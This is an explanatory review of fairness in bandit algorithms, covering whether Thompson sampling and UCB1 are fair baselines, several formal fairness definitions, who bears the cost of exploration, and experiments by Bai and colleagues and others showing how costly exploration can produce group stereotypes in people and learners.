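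Tufa's first two picks both fail with probability 0.04, so the optimal learner gives up on the better group in at least 4 percent of runs. More patience makes this mistake rarer but doesn't rule it out. If a point in the next round is worth 99 percent of a point now, the same calculation shows that the learner gives up after at most four straight failures, and 0.16 percent of runs start that way.

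## Why the two policies are taken as fair, and which definitions they meet

An agent that neglects some groups isn't necessarily prejudiced if even an optimal learner can abandon a good group after two failures. The argument for treating Thompson sampling and UCB1 as fair baselines is roughly as follows.

- Both policies treat all the groups alike at the start.
- During the run, they respond only to the results they observe.
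- They have no tastes. A pick is worth the reward it brings, and nothing extra because of who receives it.
- They earn nearly as much reward as any policy could.

If an agent concentrates its choices more than these policies do on the same task, the excess probably comes from something other than good learning. *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence* lists the traditional explanations for stereotypes: motives that favour one's own group, cognitive biases, the advantages of a majority, and real differences between groups. None of these applies to Thompson sampling in the equal-arms condition, so any concentration it shows there must have another cause.

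### Testing the premises

If a policy treats the groups alike at the start, swapping two groups' names wouldn't change the probability of anything that follows. In the equal-arms condition, each of the four groups therefore gets an average of ten of the 40 picks. Chen and Lu assume this property in all the algorithms they study and note that practically every standard algorithm has it. The picks in a single run can still be very unequal, as Thompson sampling's allocations show.

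An equal chance beforehand may not satisfy the people who depend on the result. In Chen and Lu's example, a platform shows users the work of competing creators, who may find it unfair and leave if their traffic depends heavily on luck. Chen and Lu conclude that the platform should stop learning and divide the traffic by a fixed rule if the harm to the platform from this unpredictability rises faster than the square of the traffic's standard deviation.

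Some standards that sound stricter also constrain only the average over runs. *Fair Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Russo and Vannella, 2024) studies how to find the best arm quickly while giving every arm some minimum share. It distinguishes a guarantee on an arm's expected number of picks from "sample-path fairness", which averages the share the arm gets in each run. The two are identical when all runs have the same length. Thompson sampling gives each of four equal arms an average share of 25 percent on either measure, however uneven the individual runs are.

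UCB1 treats the groups alike only if the program breaks ties at random. Breaking ties by list order does little harm in UCB1, because the bonus soon leads the program to try the other groups, but it matters far more in a policy with no bonus. With uniform priors and a success rate of 0.9, a greedy program that breaks ties by list order picks the first group all 40 times in about 89 percent of runs.

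The policies respond only to results, but those results come from other people. Each round of Bai et al.'s game brings new members of the four groups, so if Thompson sampling passes over a Weki because the last two Wekis failed, it rejects someone who had nothing to do with those failures. Economists call this statistical discrimination, and a learner can practise it without preferring any group. Bai and colleagues used the algorithm to show that maximising long-term reward is enough to produce mistaken impressions of groups. Their result explains how a stereotype could arise without prejudice, but it does not show how to treat people fairly.

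The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim about earnings. Greedy choice with random tie-breaking also treats the groups alike at the start, responds only to results and has no built-in preference for any group, but it makes a poor baseline because it earns too little when the groups differ. Chen and Lu note that research on the economics of algorithms commonly treats low regret as a workable notion of rationality. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) uses UCB and Thompson sampling as baselines for language models because both perform well. Its version of UCB has a bonus that the paper calls a heuristic, chosen for good results in practice. But good earnings don't determine how a policy divides its picks among equal groups, and the two baselines divide them differently.

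In a short game, a good learner may also concentrate its choices more than Thompson sampling does. Exploring in the last round is pointless, because nobody will use what it reveals. Suppose Reku has nine successes in nine tries and the other groups are untried. A player who knows that the game is about to end should pick Reku. Thompson sampling picks another group with probability 0.23, which loses 0.41 points on average each time. An unprejudiced player who is impatient or knows when the game ends may therefore concentrate more than Thompson sampling.

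*Inference with the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm* (2024) calls UCB fair because it picks two arms with close success rates equally often in the long run. But if the rates differ by any fixed amount, however small, the better arm eventually gets nearly all the picks. The claim does hold for equal arms, but it concerns total picks. Most formal definitions of fairness concern each group's chance of being picked in each round, and UCB1 does badly on those.

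### Never favour a group that might not be better

Joseph, Kearns and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness in Learning*, brought fairness into the study of bandits with a simple idea. However little a lender or college knows, it should never favour a worse applicant over a better one. They call an algorithm δ-fair if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds in every round and for every pair of arms:

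the chance of picking arm i exceeds the chance of picking arm j only if arm i has the higher success rate

The chances are the ones the algorithm assigns given the record so far. In the equal-arms condition all four groups have the same rate, so each must have a chance of exactly 0.25 in every round. Thompson sampling breaks this rule after its first result. If Reku succeeds, its chance rises to 0.40 and the others have 0.20 each. If it fails, its chance falls to 0.10 and the others have 0.30 each. Thompson sampling therefore breaks the rule in every run, which is too often for the allowance for error, δ, to cover.

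UCB1 breaks the rule in round 2, before it has used any results, because it must try every group once and so the first group has no chance of being picked in that round. Strict rotation also breaks the rule, though it produces a perfectly even allocation. Random assignment always obeys the rule. Joseph and colleagues describe UCB as non-fair. They also mention a weaker definition that requires equal chances only for equally good arms, but the two definitions are equivalent in the equal-arms condition.

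Their own algorithm, FairBandits, keeps an interval around each group's observed average. The half-width of the interval is

√(ln(π²(t + 1)² / 3δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of picks of that group. This makes it very likely that every interval contains the group's true rate throughout the run. While two intervals overlap, the algorithm can't be confident which group is better, so it gives both the same chance. If Tufa's interval overlaps Aima's and Aima's overlaps Reku's, all three need the same chance, even if Tufa's interval lies entirely above Reku's. In each round, FairBandits finds the group with the highest upper limit and picks at random among all the groups connected to it by such a chain of overlaps. It drops the rest for good.

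With δ = 0.05, no set of results could separate two groups in a 40-round game. Even if the agent tried only two groups, and one always succeeded while the other always failed, the half-widths would sum to more than 1, the largest possible difference between two averages. FairBandits would therefore assign at random for the whole game. With the unequal rates of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, it would lose 18 of the 36 available points and need roughly 900 rounds to separate the best group from the second best.

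Joseph and colleagues proved that a fair algorithm cannot avoid some extra regret. For k arms, the regret of FairBandits over T rounds is of order √(k³T ln(Tk/δ)). This bound is informative only after about k³ rounds, compared with about k rounds for UCB's. They then constructed tasks in which any fair algorithm does badly for about k³ rounds. Each arm's success rate is one of two neighbouring values in an increasing series, and adjacent arms share one possible value, so they have a one in four chance of being equally good. A fair algorithm has to treat adjacent arms alike until it can tell them apart, which takes about k² tries of each arm. Every arm is linked to the next in this way, so the algorithm has to pick among all k arms with equal probability until then, which takes about k³ rounds. The extra regret comes entirely from having to learn the success rates, since an agent that already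 knew them could obey the fairness rule without any regret by always picking the best arm.

### Match the chance of being the best candidate

Liu, Radanovic and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrated Fairness in Bandits*, thought this definition too weak because it lets an agent always pick a group that is only slightly better than the others, or pick at random when one group is far better.

Their alternative, calibrated fairness, requires that each group's chance of being picked equal the probability that its next candidate will be best, whatever the group's average, with ties split at random. In their example, one arm always yields a reward of 1, while the other yields 2 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The first arm has the higher average, but calibrated fairness gives the second 40 percent of the picks.

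This resembles Thompson sampling, and Liu and colleagues even see a parallel between the ordinary version and John Rawls's idea of equality of opportunity. But "best" means something different in the two cases. Thompson sampling uses the probability, under its current beliefs, that a group has the highest success rate. Calibrated fairness uses the probability, given the true rates, that the group's next result will be the highest. Liu and colleagues therefore add a step to the algorithm:

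1. Draw a plausible success rate for each group from its beta distribution, as usual.
2. Use that rate to draw a simulated success or failure for each group.
3. Pick the group with the best simulated result, choosing at random among ties.

They also start from a Beta(½, ½) prior instead of the uniform prior, Beta(1,1). The table uses the uniform prior for both rules to isolate the effect of the extra step.

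| Reku's record, the others untried | Reku's chance under ordinary Thompson sampling | Reku's chance with simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 success | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 1 failure | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 1 success, 1 failure | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 9 successes | 0.77 | 0.43 |

Over a long run, a small lucky lead still matters in ordinary Thompson sampling. The extra step reduces its effect because the simulated results stay as random as real ones. If all four groups succeed at a rate of 0.9, their estimates approach 0.9 and each group's chance of being chosen approaches 0.25.

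Liu and colleagues also want similar groups to have similar chances of being picked, which they call smooth fairness. They proved that under their rule, two groups' chances never differ by more than twice the difference between their current expected success rates. Ordinary Thompson sampling can fail this test after two picks. For example, when Reku has one success and one failure, it gets a lower chance than untried groups with the same expected rate.

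That guarantee concerns the algorithm's beliefs, which may be wrong. To make the chances fair given the true rates, Liu and colleagues have the algorithm pick at random until every group has had a set number of tries. By their formula, the algorithm must first try each group about 184 times to keep the chances of equally good groups within 0.2 of each other with 95 percent confidence, so a 40-round game would again be random assignment throughout.

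No learner can be calibrated before it knows the rates. Fairness regret measures the shortfall by adding up, over all rounds, the amounts by which groups' chances of being picked fall below their calibrated values. In the equal-arms condition, Thompson sampling falls short by 0.15 in round 2, whether its first pick succeeded or failed. Whenever UCB1's scores aren't tied, it gives one group a chance of 1 and the other three no chance, so it falls short by 0.75. This is the largest possible shortfall in one round, even though UCB1's total picks come out nearly even.

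### Guaranteed shares and shares in proportion to merit

A definition based on total picks suits UCB1 better. In *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problem*, Patil, Ghalme and colleagues (2019) give each arm a quota r below 1/k, where k is the number of arms. After any t rounds, the arm must have been picked at least rt times, rounded down, minus a tolerance that the designer chooses. One of their motivating cases is an advertising system that could learn to show an ad mostly to men because that brings in more revenue. A quota would guarantee that women see a minimum share of the ads shown.

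If every group has a quota of 20 percent and the tolerance is zero, each group must have at least eight of the 40 picks at the end. When every pick succeeds, UCB1 always meets this quota, but Thompson sampling's final allocation meets it in only 1.3 percent of runs. UCB1 can miss the quota when results vary. In the worked example where Tufa failed once and the others kept succeeding, Tufa had one pick after ten rounds, but the quota required two.

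Patil and colleagues' solution works with any learning algorithm. Before each round, the program checks whether any arm has fallen behind its quota by more than the tolerance. If so, it picks the arm that is furthest behind, and otherwise the learning algorithm chooses. They proved that this satisfies the quotas after every round of every run, which is a much stronger guarantee than an equal average over many runs. The quotas don't reduce the points earned in the equal-arms condition, but when groups differ, the loss grows in proportion to the length of the run. With the unequal rates and 20 percent quotas, even a fully informed agent would lose 14.4 of the 36 available points.

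Minimum guarantees can also apply to reward. *On the Low-Complexity of Fair Learning for Combinatorial Multi-Armed Bandit* (2025) studies tasks in which the agent can pick several arms at once and each arm must yield some minimum reward on average. A reward minimum benefits weaker arms, because they must be picked more often to yield the same amount. An arm with a success rate of 0.9 must be picked in 10 percent of rounds to yield 0.09 points per round, while an arm with a rate of 0.3 must be picked in 30 percent.

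Wang, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits*, object that quotas ignore merit and that ordinary bandit algorithms keep promoting a music site's most popular album even if others are almost as good. Their definition makes each arm's chance of being picked proportional to its merit, which is an increasing function, chosen by the designer, of the arm's average reward. Their version of Thompson sampling draws a plausible average for every arm, computes merits from those draws, and picks an arm with probability proportional to its merit. In the equal-arms condition, the groups have equal merit under any merit function, so each should have a 0.25 chance of being picked. Ordinary Thompson sampling therefore fails this definition after its first result, and UCB1 fails it whenever it picks one group with certainty.

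The definitions differ much more when the groups' success rates are far apart. The table shows the highest-earning policy that meets each definition, for an agent that already knows the success rates are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9.

| Definition | Share of the 0.1 group | 0.3 group | 0.5 group | 0.9 group | Expected points in 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never favour a worse group | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 36 |
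| Calibrated fairness | 5% | 14% | 24% | 57% | 27.2 |
| In proportion to success rate | 6% | 17% | 28% | 50% | 25.8 |
| At least 20 percent each | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% | 21.6 |
| Even split | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 18 |

Wang, Bai and colleagues describe calibrated fairness as a special case of their own definition, with success rate as the merit, but the table shows that the two definitions give different shares. No other merit function would make the shares match in general. With two groups, calibrated fairness gives odds of 5 to 3 for success rates of 0.75 and 0.5, and the same odds for 0.5 and 0.25. If the chances of selection were proportional to merit, the odds for 0.75 and 0.25 would be the product of these two odds, 25 to 9, but calibrated fairness gives 3 to 1.

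### Who pays for exploration

So far, the groups have been the options themselves. In medicine or navigation, the groups are usually the people the algorithm serves, and the options are treatments or routes. Each time the algorithm explores, someone gets an option that looks worse than another, for the benefit of people who come later.

*The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) examines whether the presence of a majority can make a minority worse off. In its example, an algorithm sends each driver over one of two bridges. The majority, 95 percent of all drivers, can reach only the top bridge. Within the minority, 95 percent can reach only the bottom bridge, and the rest can reach either. The algorithm is LinUCB, a version of UCB that uses descriptions of the users and options.

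When LinUCB serves everyone, it soon has plenty of data about the top bridge, so its bonus sends minority drivers who have a choice to the bottom one. If it served only the minority, it would have more data about the bottom bridge and would send them to the top one. When the top bridge is slightly better, the majority's data therefore makes the minority worse off. The minority's regret grows as √T over T trips, whereas it would stay below a constant without the majority. When the bottom bridge is better, the majority's presence helps the minority by as much. Raghavan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always match the better of these two outcomes.

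The harm in this example is small. In a million trips, about 2,500 drivers have a choice. The difference between the bridges is 1/√T, so each of these drivers loses at most 0.001 points by taking the wrong one. The result shows that extra data can hurt a group, but not that the damage is large in practice.

They also note that greedy choice never sacrifices the current user's interests for those of later users. They proved that when users and options are varied enough, greedy choice does nearly as well as any algorithm and the harm to the minority almost disappears. Greedy choice can therefore be the better policy for groups when they are the users, although it can exclude groups when they are the options.

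Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, found a more serious problem. Suppose two groups of patients can both receive a treatment of unknown value, and each group also has a better treatment that only it can receive. Group B's private treatment is better than group A's, so a patient in A gives up less by trying the shared one. A policy that minimises total regret therefore makes A do practically all the exploring. KL-UCB, a refined version of UCB, does this without being designed to. While nobody tries the shared treatment, its score rises slowly, and it passes the value of A's private treatment before it reaches that of B's. A patient in A then receives the shared treatment and the score drops, so it almost never gets high enough for a patient in B to receive that treatment.

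Baek and Farias proved that under every policy whose long-run regret is as low as possible, a group whose best option is worse than every other group's gains nothing from sharing data, compared with learning on its own. Such policies are used as baselines partly because they earn as much as possible, and here that directly causes the unfairness. The theorem has no counterpart in the equal-arms condition, because every pick there has the same expected reward.

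Their remedy is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the sum of the logarithms of the groups' gains from sharing data. It favours a transfer if one group's gain rises by a larger percentage than the other's falls. In a simulation with two groups and 3,000 rounds, the bargaining solution raised total regret by 4.7 percent. They also fitted a model to the records of 5,700 patients on warfarin, a blood thinner whose right dose varies widely, and calculated how the gains would be divided among three racial groups. The regret-minimising policy gave gains of 23.7, 69.2 and 7.6, and the bargaining solution gave 25.6, 49.4 and 24.6. Total gains fell by only 0.8 percent. The warfarin figures are long-run calculations from a fitted model, so they don't show how patients would fare in a trial.

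### What the definitions leave of the argument

A defender of the baselines can reply that these definitions are meant for other questions. Joseph and colleagues ask whether anyone had a lower chance of being chosen in some round without good evidence that their group was worse. Patil and colleagues ask whether every group got a large enough share of the allocations, and Baek and Farias ask how the reward lost to exploration was divided among groups. A researcher who compares an agent with Thompson sampling wants to know whether a learner with no preferences could have produced the same allocation. Thompson sampling can be a good standard for that question even if it fails every definition of fairness between arms.

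The reply works, but anyone who makes it can no longer claim that the baseline's allocations are fair. If an agent matches Thompson sampling, learning and luck may be enough to explain its choices, but the complaint about an unequal result still applies.

The deeper disagreement is about how an agent should treat groups before it knows whether they are equal. Under Joseph and colleagues' definition, it must give them the same chance until the evidence is strong. In a 40-round game, that would mean equal chances throughout, and the agent would miss half the available points if the groups were unequal. Thompson sampling uses weak evidence immediately, so after one success a group is twice as likely to be picked as any other. Someone who thinks that one good hire is no reason to prefer the next applicant from the same group has grounds to reject Thompson sampling as a standard of fairness, however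 low its regret.

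## Simulations and experiments with people

Thompson sampling acts immediately on weak evidence, which makes it a doubtful standard of fairness but a useful way to explain how people come to treat groups unequally. Psychologists have asked whether a learner with no prejudice can end up believing that equally good groups differ. Bai et al. studied this with simulations and then with 2,404 online participants, using the Toma City game and its four invented groups.

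### A stereotype from an unprejudiced learner

Bai et al. ran 50 simulations of 40 rounds each and compared several versions of the game. The simulated player chose either by Thompson sampling or at random. The groups either all had a success rate of 0.9 or had rates of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. The player started with a uniform prior for every group, or with Beta(10,1) for one favoured group.

With equal groups and uniform priors, the Thompson sampler picked one group far more than the others and ended the game with a higher estimate of that group's success rate. The urn argument predicts this concentration when most picks succeed. The random player picked the groups about equally and estimated their rates more accurately. When the groups really differed, Thompson sampling mostly picked the 0.9 group and got most of the rates about right, though its estimate for the least-picked group was still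 wrong. It settled sooner when its prior favoured one group.

Bai et al. ranked the groups in each run from most to least picked before averaging the runs. Without this step, lopsided runs would cancel out because different groups lead in different runs. But ranking makes any set of runs look somewhat lopsided. Even under random assignment, the top-ranked group averages about 13 picks out of 40, so a random player is a better baseline than an even split of ten picks each, which is slightly too strict.

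These results make it hard to treat agreement with Thompson sampling as proof of fairness. In Bai et al.'s account, the algorithm itself produces unequal treatment and mistaken beliefs about the neglected groups. A recruiter whose choices match the algorithm's may therefore have formed the kind of inaccurate stereotype that Bai et al. set out to explain.

Dynamic programming can find the best policy for a game of known length by working out the best pick for every possible record in the last round, then in the round before it, and so on back to the start. Bai et al. report in a footnote that this optimal solution is also consistent with their results. To see why, suppose two rounds remain, Reku has one success and the other groups are untried. Picking Reku next and then whichever group looks best earns 1.33 points on average, while trying another group first earns 1.17. Further successes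 only make Reku look better, so an optimal player stays with a successful first group at least until its first failure. By contrast, Thompson sampling returns to Reku after one success with a probability of only 0.40.

### What people did when they could choose

For their first experiment, Bai et al. recruited 399 people through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Some chose whom to ask for help in each round ("self-select"), and others met people the program chose for them ("random-meet"). The experiment also varied whether the groups had equal success rates and whether participants read a flattering description of one group before they started, for example that Rekus are wealthy and generous. Crossing these three factors gave eight conditions with about 50 people in each.

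To measure how evenly people divided their picks, Bai et al. used a partner-choice score:

score = 1 − (the sum of the squared shares of the picks)

With four groups, the score is 0.75 for an even allocation and 0 if every pick goes to one group. An allocation of 31, 4, 3 and 2 picks scores 0.38. For the second measure, participants estimated after the game how many times out of 100 working with a member of each group would earn a point. The standard deviation of the four estimates shows how different the groups seemed to them.

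In the equal-arms condition with no flattering description, people who chose for themselves had an average score of 0.52. The random-meet participants, who served as the control group, all scored exactly 0.75 because the program showed them each group ten times. The difference gives a Cohen's d of 1.15, or 1.15 times the typical spread of the scores. Because the control scores couldn't vary, the typical spread is smaller and d is larger. Someone who chose by rolling dice would also have scored below the control group, at about 0.73.

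The estimates are therefore more informative. Ranked from best to worst, the four groups received average estimates of 93, 88, 83 and 76 from random-meet participants, and 86, 67, 57 and 42 from self-select participants. The standard deviation across the four groups was 6.6 for random-meet participants and 18.0 for self-select participants (Cohen's d = 1.14). Self-select participants also rated the groups as differing more in warmth and competence (d = 0.77). The lowest estimate, 42, is below the 50 that a uniform prior gives an untried group. Either early failures or a habit of thinking poorly of ignored groups could explain this.

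When the groups really differed, participants mostly found the best one and judged the rates more accurately. A flattering description of one group made equal groups seem even more different.

Bai et al. describe people's behaviour as consistent with Thompson sampling. The average scores support this roughly:

| 40 picks among four equal groups | Average partner-choice score |
|---|---|
| Perfectly even | 0.75 |
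| Random choice | 0.73 |
| Thompson sampling, if every pick succeeds | 0.59 |
| People choosing for themselves, second experiment | 0.57 |
| People choosing for themselves, first experiment | 0.52 |
| One group every time | 0 |

At a success rate of 0.9, occasional failures should make the Thompson sampler choose other groups more often and raise its score somewhat above 0.59. So people probably concentrated a little more than the algorithm would have. UCB1 stays close to 0.75 in this condition, and by that standard the average participant concentrated far too much.

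The spread of the scores fits Thompson sampling much less well. When every pick succeeds, the algorithm's scores have a standard deviation of 0.12 across runs, while people's scores had standard deviations of 0.27 and 0.24 in the two experiments. Scores cannot exceed 0.75, so standard deviations this large require that some participants gave nearly nine tenths of their picks to one group while others spread theirs fairly evenly. Thompson sampling gives one group at least 36 of 40 successful picks in only about 1 percent of runs. People's average score is close to the algorithm's partly because participants' high and low scores offset each other.

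### Is it the choosing or the sample?

Self-select participants might see differences between groups because they saw uneven samples, or because being in control changes how people judge. Bai et al. separated these explanations in a second experiment with 2,005 people, all playing with equal groups and no flattering description. They kept the two earlier conditions and added two in which participants watched the sequence of choices made by an earlier self-select participant. Participants in one of the new conditions saw the original results, while those in the other saw the same results in shuffled order, so successes were no longer matched to the choices that had produced them.

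| Condition | Average estimates, best- to worst-ranked group | Standard deviation of the estimates | Cohen's d against random-meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-meet | 90, 84, 77, 68 | 8.8 | |
| Own choices | 84, 72, 62, 52 | 12.9 | 0.43 |
| Another person's choices and results | 89, 75, 65, 54 | 14.3 | 0.55 |
| Another person's choices, results shuffled | 91, 79, 70, 59 | 12.8 | 0.43 |

People who only watched saw slightly larger differences than people who chose, so control over the choices can't be the main cause. Bai et al. hadn't predicted this, though they had correctly predicted that shuffling would reduce the differences. Nearly three quarters of the extra spread remained after shuffling, so seeing some groups more often than others seems to matter more than which results came with them.

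With more than nine times as many people in each condition, the effect on partner choice was about as large as in the first experiment (d = 1.06), but the effect on estimates fell from 1.14 to 0.43. The first experiment's estimate of how much people concentrate their choices was therefore about right, but its estimate of how much free choice distorts beliefs was probably too high.

### Hiring for twenty different jobs

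Real stereotypes can mix good and bad traits. People may think of one group as competent but cold and another as warm but incompetent. In *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence*, Bai, Griffiths and Fiske asked whether exploration could produce this pattern too.

The researchers first had 100 people rate 24 occupations, and kept the 20 that fell clearly into one of four combinations of status and trust. For example, doctors have high status and high trust, lawyers high status and low trust, childcare aides low status and high trust, and garbage collectors low status and low trust. In the main experiment, 403 people acted as hiring consultants to the mayor of Toma City. In each of 40 rounds, a job opened, and participants immediately saw the result of recommending someone from one of four groups, the Tufas, Aimas, Rekus and Wekis. In the adaptive condition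 they made the recommendations themselves, and in the random condition they watched the mayor recommend groups at random. Every group succeeded in every job 90 percent of the time.

The outcome measure was entropy, which is high when recommendations spread evenly over the 16 combinations of group and job type. Average entropy was 2.17 in the adaptive condition and 2.65 in the random one, equivalent to even spreads over about nine and 14 combinations respectively. Participants in the adaptive condition also rated the groups as further apart in trustworthiness and competence, although this difference was less pronounced, at 1.86 against 1.53 on the dispersion measure. Participants generalised between similar jobs, so someone who had found that Rekus made good custodians might then recommend them as cashiers and dishwashers.

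The simulated learner for this task is a contextual bandit, meaning that it sees a description of each job before choosing. It codes status as x₁ and trust as x₂, each +1 for high or −1 for low, and predicts each group's success from two weights:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂))

The prior on the weights is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 for every group. In each round, the learner draws a pair of weights for each group from its current beliefs, computes each group's predicted chances for the current job, and picks the group with the highest. This is Thompson sampling with a different set of beliefs. Its entropy was 0.65 below that of random choice, a larger gap than people showed (0.48).

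The learner starts with no preference for any group, but its formula forces a group's predicted chances of success as doctors and as garbage collectors to add up to 1, because the two jobs are coded (+1, +1) and (−1, −1). If one Tufa succeeds as a doctor, the most probable weights give Tufas a 0.66 chance as doctors and only 0.34 as garbage collectors. The learner cannot represent the true chances, which are 0.9 in both jobs. *Costly Exploration Produces Stereotypes With Dimensions of Warmth and Competence* mentions an intercept common to all groups, which would loosen the constraint, but the model equations don't include one. Some of the simulated sorting of groups into job types may therefore come from the formula and not from exploration. The experimental result doesn't depend on the formula, since it wasn't imposed on the people who took part.

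In an example with small real differences, one group had a success rate of 0.9 in each job type and the other three had 0.8. The simulated learner gave at least 98 percent of the jobs of each type to a single group, and for three of the four types it wasn't the best group. When the rates were 0.9 and 0.1, the learner found the best group every time.

### Making exploration cheaper

If people neglect groups because trying them means giving up likely rewards, they should spread their choices more when they have less to give up. Bai, Griffiths and Fiske tested this with another 807 people, split between a control condition and three interventions. In one, participants earned a bonus that shrank each time they hired the same group for the same type of job. Another lowered every success rate from 0.9 to 0.1 without telling participants. The last made two of the four groups unavailable in 90 percent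 of rounds, with travel restrictions given as the reason.

All three interventions raised entropy, by 0.39, 0.40 and 0.32. The travel restrictions would have raised it whatever people wanted, since even a recruiter with a fixed favourite would have had to pick someone else in about 45 percent of rounds. The bonus paid people directly for variety. Lowering the success rate is the most interesting test because it left people free to concentrate their choices and didn't instruct them to explore. It also reduced the perceived differences between groups about twice as much as either of the other interventions. Once the researchers controlled for demographics, the reduction under travel restrictions missed the significance threshold they had set for three comparisons.

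A low success rate is hardly a practical remedy, because most hires then fail. But the result agrees with the theory that a learner with a uniform prior concentrates its picks less when most of them fail.

Wu and colleagues later reused human scores from this line of research to compare language models with people.

### Learners who share their results

Recruiters rarely learn alone. In *Collective Bias Emerges Even from Rational Social Learning*, Gao and Bai (2025) studied a market with ten managers and ten groups of candidates. They compared managers who saw only their own results with managers who saw everybody's, using Thompson samplers, GPT-4o agents, and 2,000 people in committees of ten as the managers.

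When one group was better, sharing helped the Thompson samplers find it about 170 rounds earlier and earn 2 percent more, and it helped people earn 17 percent more. When all the groups were equally good, sharing did not raise earnings, but it concentrated the market's hires. The table gives the entropy of all ten managers' combined hires, calculated from the drops that Gao and Bai report. An even split among ten groups has an entropy of 3.32 bits.

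| Managers | Rounds | Entropy without sharing | Entropy with sharing | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson samplers | 1,000 | 3.27 | 2.90 | 11% |
| GPT-4o agents | 200 | 2.93 | 1.22 | 58% |
| People | 50 | 3.08 | 1.59 | 49% |

Isolated Thompson samplers together spread their hires across groups more evenly than samplers who share information. Most of this difference comes from adding the managers' hires together, and it doesn't show that each isolated manager is fairer. If every hire succeeded, a single sampler choosing among ten groups would finish with an average entropy of about 2.8 bits. Ten isolated samplers would each be that lopsided but have different favourites, so their combined hires would have an entropy of about 3.3 bits. Ten samplers who share everything learn from one record, so the whole market would behave much like a single sampler, again at about 2.8 bits. The simulations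 gave similar figures, 3.27 bits for isolated samplers and 2.90 for those who share. Sharing makes the samplers agree on a favourite, which is much worse for a neglected group because it can no longer find work with another manager.

Gao and Bai's data on people's beliefs are mixed. After the game, participants divided 100 imaginary jobs among the groups. About 31 percent of the isolated participants gave all 100 to one group, compared with 20 percent of those who had shared results. But the other isolated participants spread the jobs more widely, so average entropy was higher without sharing, at 1.35 against 1.17. Gao and Bai conclude that sharing made the allocations of both individuals and whole committees more concentrated.

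People who shared results still concentrated their hires far more than Thompson samplers did, as if they had split them evenly among only three groups. They may have been following raw counts, because the screen showed each group's total successes and failures across the committee, and a popular group had the most successes just because it had the most hires. When participants described their strategies, those who had shared results mentioned the "highest" option about four times as often as isolated participants did. A Thompson sampler would compare success rates and account for the greater uncertainty about groups with fewer hires.

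The GPT-4o result is harder to interpret because Gao and Bai had to adjust the prompts before the agents played sensibly. In early trials, some agents cycled through the options and others stuck with one regardless of the results. The final figures come from ten runs per condition with one carefully chosen prompt.

How much sharing concentrates a market also depends on the algorithm. In Gao and Bai's simulations, sharing results lowered entropy by 11 percent for Thompson samplers, 0.3 percent for UCB learners, and 36 percent for learners who took the best-looking option 90 percent of the time and otherwise chose at random. The prior mattered even more. Thompson samplers with a Beta(1,9) prior, which gives every group a low expected success rate, ended up choosing one group almost exclusively when they shared results, because the first group to do well stood out sharply. A pessimistic but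 unprejudiced committee could therefore exclude nine out of ten equally good groups.

*Rational Social Learning Makes Group Hiring More Efficient and Biased*, a later version of the study, adds hiring professionals and reports the same pattern. But learning from others doesn't always strengthen a bias. *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias* (2022) describes experiments with 585 people in which following the majority led people to take favourable risks that many would have avoided alone. This fits the unequal-groups result, since following others can correct individual mistakes when there is a better option to find.

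### Many short episodes

Thompson sampling keeps exploring, which helps in later rounds, but a person who makes only a few decisions has little reason to explore. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, studied a long sequence of such people, for example shoppers who read earlier reviews, buy a few times and leave a review themselves. Each person sees the full record, then makes m decisions using the policy that is best for those m decisions alone.

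Earlier work, including *Bandit Social Learning* (2023), studied people who each make one decision. They choose greedily, so everyone in the sequence can settle on the worse option. People who make several decisions have a reason to explore, because they can use what they discover in the first round in later rounds. It seems plausible that many small amounts of exploration would add up to enough to find the better option.

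Banihashem and colleagues proved that when people choose in turn, each for one episode, they can collectively explore the better arm too little. Their main theorem covers two arms with beta priors, a small penalty for each pick, and the option to skip a round. For any priors and episode length, there is a fixed positive probability that the better arm gets only a limited number of picks, however many people come later. Average regret therefore grows in proportion to the number of people. This holds whether people care about their total reward, their best result or their worst one.

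This happens because a short episode limits how many successes a newcomer can see. Suppose Aima's record is so long that its expected rate stays at 0.7, while Tufa, starting from a uniform prior, has failed twice and has an expected rate of 0.25. A newcomer with five decisions could see at most four successes from Tufa before the last decision, which would raise its expected rate only to 0.625. Trying Tufa therefore can't change what the newcomer should do and only loses points. The next newcomer faces the same record and makes the same choice. If Tufa's true rate is 0.9, every later newcomer misses the better option because of two unlucky results.

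Longer episodes make this much less likely. With 40 decisions instead of five, Tufa would need 17 straight failures before a newcomer was sure to ignore it on these grounds. Banihashem and colleagues' lower bound on the probability of failure shrinks exponentially as episodes get longer, but they leave open how fast the true probability falls. In one exception to their result, picks cost nothing, skipping isn't allowed and only the best result counts. A person who succeeds in the first round then doesn't care what happens next, and random choices in the remaining rounds provide enough exploration for everyone.

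A hiring record built by many short-term recruiters may therefore show less exploration than one long run of Thompson sampling, even if every recruiter was unprejudiced and did what was best over their own few hires.

### The algorithms as models of people

Most of this research uses Thompson sampling to describe how people might behave. Bai et al. chose it over the optimal policy partly because earlier psychological experiments, including Gershman's *Deconstructing the human algorithms for exploration* (2018), had supported it as an account of human exploration. If people depart from Thompson sampling when it is used this way, the description is wrong, whereas if it is used as a standard, the people may be wrong.

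Thompson sampling and UCB respond differently to uncertainty, so psychologists can test which better describes people's choices by varying the groups' averages and record lengths separately. For example, two groups might both have an expected rate of 0.5, one with a success and a failure on its record and the other untried. Thompson sampling picks each with probability one half, since both distributions are symmetric around 0.5. A UCB rule that scores the groups by expected rate plus an uncertainty bonus always picks the untried one. If both groups instead have equally long records and one has a slightly better average, UCB always picks the better one, however short the records are. Thompson sampling picks it only slightly more often when the records are short and more reliably as they grow.

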